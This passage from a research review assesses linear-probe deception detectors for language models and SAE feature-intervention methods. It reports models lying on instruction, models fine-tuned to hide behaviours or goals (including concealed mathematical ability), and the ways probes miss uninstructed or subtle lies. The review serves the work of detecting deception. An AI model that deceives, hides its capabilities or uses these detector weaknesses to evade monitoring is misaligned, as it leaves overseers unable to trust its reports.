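The two labels would agree in 89% of Gemini's runs and 66% of DeepSeek's. At 100% agreement, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, one cannot tell from the training data which label a readout has learned. The instruction explains about 61% of the variation in lying for Gemini and 13% for DeepSeek. The prompt with the instruction also gave the agents a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone might have had a smaller effect.

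The four cells also differ in whether the model obeyed. If models should be honest by default, a model obeys when it lies on request or tells the truth without the instruction, and disobeys in the other two cells. Obedience therefore corresponds to the interaction term in the analysis of variance. Researchers who collect only the two easy cells never see the model disobey, so they cannot tell whether their readout also responds to obedience.

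### A probe trained on the instruction alone

Much recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers insert a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as if the model had written it. In one copy, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive person. The researchers then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt the model received.

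The regression excludes the last five tokens of each statement. Both copies stop at a point like "The blue whale is the", before the text has become true or false, so the probe cannot simply detect false statements. But the training data also contain no lies. The probe is trained to detect the instruction, in the hope that the instruction puts the model in a state that also occurs when it lies for other reasons.

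The original tests supported this hope. Jayabahu reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios that included a model concealing insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) classes the deception in that scenario as spontaneous. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code had calculated this threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. Testing on ordinary chats also does little to rule out the confound, because they contain no instruction to deceive, so a probe that detected only the instruction wouldn't flag them either.

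Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. In an analysis of variance, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They concluded that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of the statements. However, a probe that detected certain kinds of instruction might show the same pattern.

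The original pair of prompts gave an AUC of 0.984 on a game whose prompt tells the model to lie. The same pair gave 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair because it did best on those questions.

Jayabahu tested whether this kind of probe works without a lie. In his game, the system prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. He inserted replies that stated no value, so none could be a lie. The probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

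### Lies and truths under the same prompt

If a probe detects only the instruction, it should fail when lies and truthful answers follow the same prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

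At first, the false answers came from the personas and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, so the prompt alone revealed which was which. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. These are the AUCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive prompts (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
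| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same scenario (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| All four cells (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An instruction detector would give both answers about the same score, so its AUC would be near 0.5. The first two probes fell below that. An AUC of 0.328 means that the probe usually gave the false answer the higher honesty score.

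Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes were responding to disobedience, since a model told to play a flat-earther breaks character when it answers truthfully. They tested this using sums without personas. One prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and they compared the probes' scores for "(13)", the correct answer in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", a wrong answer in the right brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception tended to give reversed scores elsewhere too.

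Disobedience does not explain all of these results. The DolusChat probe did worst on the formatting test, but its score barely fell when the persona prompts were the same. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on the formatting test but only 0.171 on the personas. Von Klinski and colleagues took this as a sign that other confounders remain.

The researchers trained their own probe on all four combinations of truth and instruction. They inserted true and false statements after a neutral request for a fact, and right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions after an instruction to answer wrongly. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The persona result is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. But the researchers wrote the answers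 in the training data, so the probe learned to recognise false statements rather than a decision to deceive, and it might miss a model that misleads by leaving something out.

### Models that stay honest when told to lie

Another test is whether a lie detector can separate runs in which a model told to lie actually lies from runs in which it tells the truth anyway. Jayabahu tried this with his secret-value game, holding out one wording of the instructions at a time. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers to rivals. The AUCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080.

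With 25 of each, the standard error of an uninformative score would be about 0.08, so 0.607 could easily be chance. The 0.080 is too low to be chance, but it is in the wrong direction. The probes were trained on different wordings, which may explain why their results disagree, but neither appears to detect lies.

Cooney and colleagues tested a probe on lies and honest answers produced by the same prompt. The prompt told the model to assume that the user was of a particular gender and to deny knowing this. The model then lied when users asked about their gender, but answered honestly when they asked about other things, such as their age. The probe, which had been trained on honest and deceptive prompts, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) near 0.5, no better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues concluded that the probe does not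 generalise to this style of lying. However, a probe that detects the instruction to lie would also have failed, because the instruction was present for every question.

Their own "Did you lie?" probe did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93. This probe reads the activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Its success here and its failure on the personas make sense if it responds to both lying and disobedience. The gender prompt allowed the model to obey on every question, whereas a model told to play a flat-earther disobeys if it answers truthfully. But the lies and honest answers were about different topics, which may have helped the probe.

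Jayabahu also shows that a reversed score does not mean the model has hidden or lost the truth. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then trained a probe to read the secret value from conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC at the last layer was 0.006. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUC of 1.000. In ally conversations, the secret value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the secret value, so the second probe may only have found a copy of it.

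### Lies that nobody asked for

The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) varies why models lie and what they lie about. Some models lie because they are instructed to, others because of fine-tuning or a harmful request. The lies concern facts about the world, information in the model's context, or the model itself. Cooney and colleagues report that the detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of these settings.

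Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its datasets to test readouts on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. These are the AUCs for logistic regression at an earlier and a later layer:

| Why the model lies | What it lies about | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells it to convince the user | Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning to keep a secret | The user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
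| The question has a harmful purpose | Answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The question has a harmful purpose | Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The readout did best on lies told under an explicit instruction. On the harmful-purpose dataset, it ranked the lie as more honest than the truth about 87% of the time. Cooney and colleagues found wrong labels in this dataset, but random labelling errors would pull the AUC towards 0.5, not below it. A more likely explanation is that a false denial of dangerous knowledge looks like a routine safety refusal, while an honest admission looks like misbehaviour. Readouts trained on part of the dataset reached 0.94 or more on the rest, so the activations did differ between lies and truths.

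Cooney and colleagues tried to make uninstructed lies easier to verify. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behavior, such as making up citations, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. The balanced accuracy of the probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these examples. But its AUC was still 0.75, so it ranked many of the lies correctly and lost most of its accuracy because the threshold for flagging a lie no longer suited the data.

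*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results from eight fine-tuned models that denied having hidden goals. Four kinds of probe had median AUCs of 0.89 to 0.91, although none exceeded 0.64 on a model that hid its mathematical ability. Asking the models whether they had responded truthfully worked just as well, with a median AUC of 0.91.

The best evidence that an instruction detector can find uninstructed lies comes from Luikham's experiments on Llama-3.1-70B. He wrote scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged which replies were deceptive. A probe trained only on activations from prompts with honest or deceptive instructions, taken before the model began its reply, distinguished uninstructed lies from honest replies with an AUC of 0.918. A probe trained on uninstructed lies reached an AUC of 0.999 on instructed ones.

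Recognising which of Luikham's scenarios might produce more lies seems unlikely to explain much of the probe's performance, because activations at the end of the prompt predicted uninstructed lies with an AUC of only 0.604. The 0.918 is probably somewhat optimistic, though, since it comes from the best combination of token positions. After training on instructed deception, a probe that also had to classify the type of deception recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

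Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They compared a deceptive and a truthful reply to the same scenario, so recognising the scenario could not help the probe. The probe gave the deceptive reply the higher score 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers had prompted the lie, but only 53% to 72% of the time when they had not. They trained on DolusChat rather than on pairs of instructions, so their result does not directly contradict Luikham's. They also warn that the lies their probe missed were subtle.

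### Deciding which statements are lies

People also find subtle lies hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which is narrower than lying because the model must be trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

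Fine-tuning can teach a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice as a reflex, without any strategy for changing what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes to match, but they think each example takes careful work.

A model given a deceptive role may be playing a character, with no intention of misleading anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so that a false answer is sincere. The cell for instructed lies is the easiest to fill, but for these reasons it may contain many statements that are not lies.

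Researchers can avoid the question of intent by asking only whether the model believes what it says, but they still have to establish what it believes. Cooney and colleagues did this indirectly for models fine-tuned to keep the user's gender secret, by giving them tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An older model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time, so such a model may not be lying when it denies knowing the user's gender.

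The same uncertainty affects the results for unprompted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues print one pair of replies about a logistics system that had let disguised explosives through. The probe gave both replies a score of 0.09, and this was counted as a missed lie. But the "deceptive" reply discloses the explosives, and the "truthful" one also claims that every shipment arrived without incident.

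The language model that labelled their data agreed with human judges 86% of the time. If 14% of the labels in each group were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.86. Its AUC would fall to 0.72 if 28% of the labels were wrong, and to 0.53 if 47% were. Labels may be wrong more often for subtle lies than for the data as a whole, so people would need to relabel the unprompted pairs to find out how much of the gap comes from the probe.

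## Whether features ranked by association predict the effect of interventions

Many researchers, like the GPT-2 auditor, rank SAE features by how closely they vary with a behaviour across prompts, then edit the top few to change that behaviour. This assumes that a strong association means a large effect. The assumption failed in the gambling study, where intervening on the direction a readout used to detect risky betting did not change the wager.

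*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen, October 2026) examines the assumption. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features by FDFI, a score that accounts for correlations between features when measuring how much each one helps predict the output. Removing the top feature raised the probability to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second edit changed the activation by only a quarter as much.

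Guo, Li and Chen say they chose this example post hoc, after seeing their main results. Their selection rule also required their own method to beat FDFI on the task, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The example therefore shows that a top-ranked feature can have almost no effect, but not how often this happens.

### What the observed activations leave open

Suppose two features respond to the word "keys". Both are 0 on prompts about a drink. On prompts about keys, feature 1 has a value of 2 and feature 2 has a value of 1. A numerical measure of the model's tendency to fail is 0 on the drink prompts and 1 on the keys prompts. Ranking by difference in averages puts feature 1 first, while ranking by correlation gives a tie, because both features correlate perfectly with the tendency to fail.

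Neither ranking determines what happens when a researcher removes a feature. That depends on how the rest of the network uses the two values, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each formula below fits all the observed prompts:

| Tendency to fail | Effect of removing feature 1 from a keys prompt | Effect of removing feature 2 from a keys prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ | 0 | −1 |
| *x*₁ / 2 | −1 | 0 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | −2 | +1 |
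| 3*x*₂ − *x*₁ | +2 | −3 |

Removing the top-ranked feature does nothing in the first row and makes failure more likely in the last. More prompts of the same two kinds would not help, because feature 1 would still always be twice feature 2. The researcher needs to either use prompts on which the ratio changes or edit the features.

Guo, Li and Chen prove a general version of this. Let *F*(*x*) be the model's output as a function of the activation *x*. Choose a direction ζ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define a second function

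*G*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*₀)

where *x*₀ is any one of the observed activations. The added term is zero at every observed activation, so *F* and *G* produce identical data. Every correlation, rank test, difference in averages and probe coefficient is then identical too. But if an edit moves the activation by *u* on average, its effect under *G* differs from its effect under *F* by *u* · ζ. Unless *u* is an exact combination of the observed differences, some choice of ζ makes the effect any number at all, positive or negative. In the table, ζ is a multiple of (1, −2).

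The proof assumes that nothing rules out *G*. A researcher who has the model's weights can rule it out, because the network computes one particular function. The result therefore limits what anyone can learn from activations and outputs alone.

How much an edit departs from the observed differences depends on which prompts are compared. Guo, Li and Chen compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a prompt length. Each group they tested had at most eleven prompts, while each activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers at every token. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied.

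A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, but pooling the groups reintroduces confounding. When a probe was fitted to all of a task's prompts together, differences between groups typically made up 63% to 82% of the coefficient. Such a probe mostly contrasts answers and prompt lengths, just as a robot failure readout pooled across tasks can mostly contrast the tasks.

### Why a probe can mispredict an edit

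Guo, Li and Chen predict how large an effect will be, which a ranking does not show. They fit a linear probe that predicts the output from a feature, then multiply the probe's slope by the average size of the edit. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ.

They compare it with a quantity based on the gradient, which gives the output's slope with respect to each number in the activation. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for a prompt. Multiplying it by the edit Δ and averaging over prompts gives

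α = average of Δ(*x*) · ∇*F*(*x*)

They call α the intervention attribution, and it is the score they propose for choosing features to edit. Their Theorem 1 splits the gap between the two predictions into three terms:

ρ − α = *s* + *c* − *e*

The theorem assumes that the output is a fixed, smooth function of the activation and that the edit leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. The probe must predict the output the edit acts on, apart from rescaling and noise that averages zero at every activation. Someone who trained a probe on success and failure labels would first have to refit it to the output itself. The variances must also be finite, and whatever the probe reads must vary. The theorem doesn't require normally distributed activations or a linear network.

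The first term, *s*, comes from curvature. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. A line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1, ρ is 1 and α is 3.

The second term, *c*, is omitted-variable bias, the same confounding problem as before. A probe's slope reflects everything that varies with a feature, but the edit changes only the feature itself. In the first row of the table above, failure rises by 1 when feature 1 rises by 2. The probe therefore predicts that removing feature 1 from a keys prompt will lower failure by 1, but removing it has no effect.

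The third term, *e*, can be nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but removing a feature is a large edit on some prompts and no edit on others. Suppose an activation is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is its square divided by 4. The probe's slope is 0.5 and removing the feature changes the activation by −1 on average, so ρ is −0.5. The local slope is 1 when the activation is 2, so α is the average of −2 and 0, or −1.

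In this last example, the probe is right and α is wrong. Removing the activation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5. α is based on the slope at the starting point, which may not stay the same as the activation falls to zero. α therefore predicts the effects of small edits, and researchers have to check it against measured effects for larger ones.

### How well the predictions matched measured effects

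Guo, Li and Chen tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, finding antonyms, subtracting two-digit numbers and completing sentences with one of two names, as in the GPT-2 audit. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 to test them.

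In one planned test, they steered each of the features with the largest probe coefficients by a quarter of a standard deviation. α was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The coefficients' failure is more informative than α's success, which is expected because a gradient has to predict the effect of a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

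Noise could explain some of that failure, since small groups of prompts can produce large coefficients by chance. For features selected by FDFI, α was typically 3% to 5% as large as the coefficient. In simulations where the two differed only because of noise, α was 7% to 23% as large, so noise cannot explain the whole gap. The evidence on direction is weaker. α and the coefficient had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of these features, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Of the 141 cases where both were clearly nonzero, 27 had opposite signs.

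Larger steps are a harder test for α. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest recorded activation, α still had the right sign at least 93% of the time. At five times that distance, its error was more than half its own size for most of the FDFI-selected features. The tests at these larger steps were post hoc, as was a comparison of how FDFI and α ranked the FDFI-selected features. Across 28 combinations of model and task, FDFI ranked the feature with the largest steering response first in 4 cases at a step of one standard deviation, where about 3 would be expected by chance. α ranked it first in all 28 cases at that step, in 16 at the highest recorded activation, and in 5 at five times that distance.

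Removing single features was a planned test. The table compares each prediction with the measured effect:

| Model | Right direction, gradient | Right direction, probe | Correlation with effect, gradient | Correlation with effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

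The probe's scores for direction are worse than chance mainly because of how the test works. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, where many features are inactive, so it often predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In a post hoc check, they fitted probes to each feature's average over the whole prompt, which nearly eliminated predictions of no change. The new probes still predicted changes roughly 3 to 18 times as large as α, and the predicted sign differed from α's in 16% to 54% of cases.

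The most practical comparison, also post hoc, was between sets of up to ten features that different scores had selected. The researchers removed each set on prompts they had not used to compute α or most of the other scores. The average effects below, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, follow from the results they report for each model:

| Score used to choose features | Average size of effect | Cases in which α did better | 95% interval for α's advantage |
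|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1.07 | – | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 | −0.18 to 1.44 |
| Difference in averages | 0.35 | 24 of 28 | 0.06 to 1.80 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 | 0.28 to 2.12 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 | 0.29 to 2.15 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 | 0.37 to 2.30 |

The difference in averages is the closest of these to ranking features by failures and successes, because it compares prompts in the top and bottom thirds for the answer's log-probability. α's advantage over the difference in averages is not statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons, and α's advantage over FDFI could be due to chance. FDFI had a larger average effect than α on Gemma-2-2B, and much of α's overall advantage comes from Gemma-2-9B.

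α also had a head start. Guo, Li and Chen chose its set to maximise the predicted combined effect on this very output, so its features tend to push the same way. The other scores rank features by strength of association, so their sets can mix features that raise the output with features that lower it, and the effects partly cancel. A large effect may not be a useful one either, because removing features that support the correct answer only makes the model worse.

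### Effects that come from the edit itself

Measuring an intervention settles whether that particular edit changes behaviour. The change may still come from how the researcher made the edit.

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly. The SAEs in these experiments left between 4.5% (Gemma-2-9B) and 27.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the variance unexplained. Suppose one number in an activation is 10, the SAE rebuilds it as 9, and a feature contributes 2 of that 9. A researcher who removes the feature and passes on the rebuilt activation gives the network 7. Removing the feature accounts for 2 of the 3 units lost, and reconstruction error accounts for the other 1.

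Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add the missing part back. If *h* is the original activation, *D* the decoder, and *z* and *z*′ the feature values before and after the edit, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

In the example, this gives 8. A simple check is to run the procedure without changing any feature. The activation stays exactly the same if the error is added back, but passing on the reconstruction alone may change the model's behaviour even though no feature was edited. Guo, Li and Chen kept the error in all their interventions, and the GPT-2 auditor avoided the problem by subtracting only the feature's contribution.

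An edit can also produce an activation that the model would never reach on its own, for example by making a feature far too strong or combining features that never occur together. The model's response is then weak evidence of how it normally operates. Using a value that occurs naturally, such as a feature's average over another group of runs, keeps that value in range, but its combination with other features may still be abnormal. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls such as random directions of the same size, a range of edit strengths, and measurements of behaviour that the edit should not affect.

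Even an edit of ordinary size can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues, illustrate this with an activation made of three numbers. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and (0, 0, 0) on prompt B, and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The output is 1 on A and 0 on B, entirely because of the third number. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is zero on both prompts.

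A researcher now patches from A into B along the direction (1, 1, 0), which changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0). The output becomes 1, as on prompt A, so the patch appears completely successful even though it left the third number unchanged. The patch added half the difference in the first number, which does not affect the output, to the second number, which is normally idle. Patching either of those numbers separately would not have changed the output, so testing the parts of a direction can expose the problem.

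The opposite error is also possible. If the model has two routes to the same output, removing a feature it uses may have no effect.

### What a feature with a real effect represents

A feature can affect behaviour through its normal route and still have the wrong label. The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many proposed features are too unstable to treat as components of a model. Editing one may affect several behaviours, the same edit may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

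Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and that steering sometimes failed or had unintended consequences. An average effect, such as α, can hide this variation. If an edit raises the output by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is a gain of 1. Kissane and colleagues found that a feature for refusing requests, identified in chat-formatted text, did not generalise to ordinary web text. An edit that works in one setting may therefore be poor evidence of what the feature does in another.

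Lee, Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a single neuron determines whether a translation into Spanish uses the masculine "el". In the data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. Editing the neuron changes the article, so the neuron does affect the translation. But it might detect doctors, which would make the translator biased, or men, which would not. Editing the neuron can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same change in the output. Testing it on sentences about female doctors and male nurses could.

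Steering also cannot show whether a feature responds to the condition or the outcome when the two vary together. If steering a feature changed a gambling model's bets, that would show that the feature affects betting, but the feature could still be responding either to the betting rule or to the losses that the rule produces. Testing the feature on the invented game histories described earlier, which vary the rule and the losses separately, could show which one it responds to.
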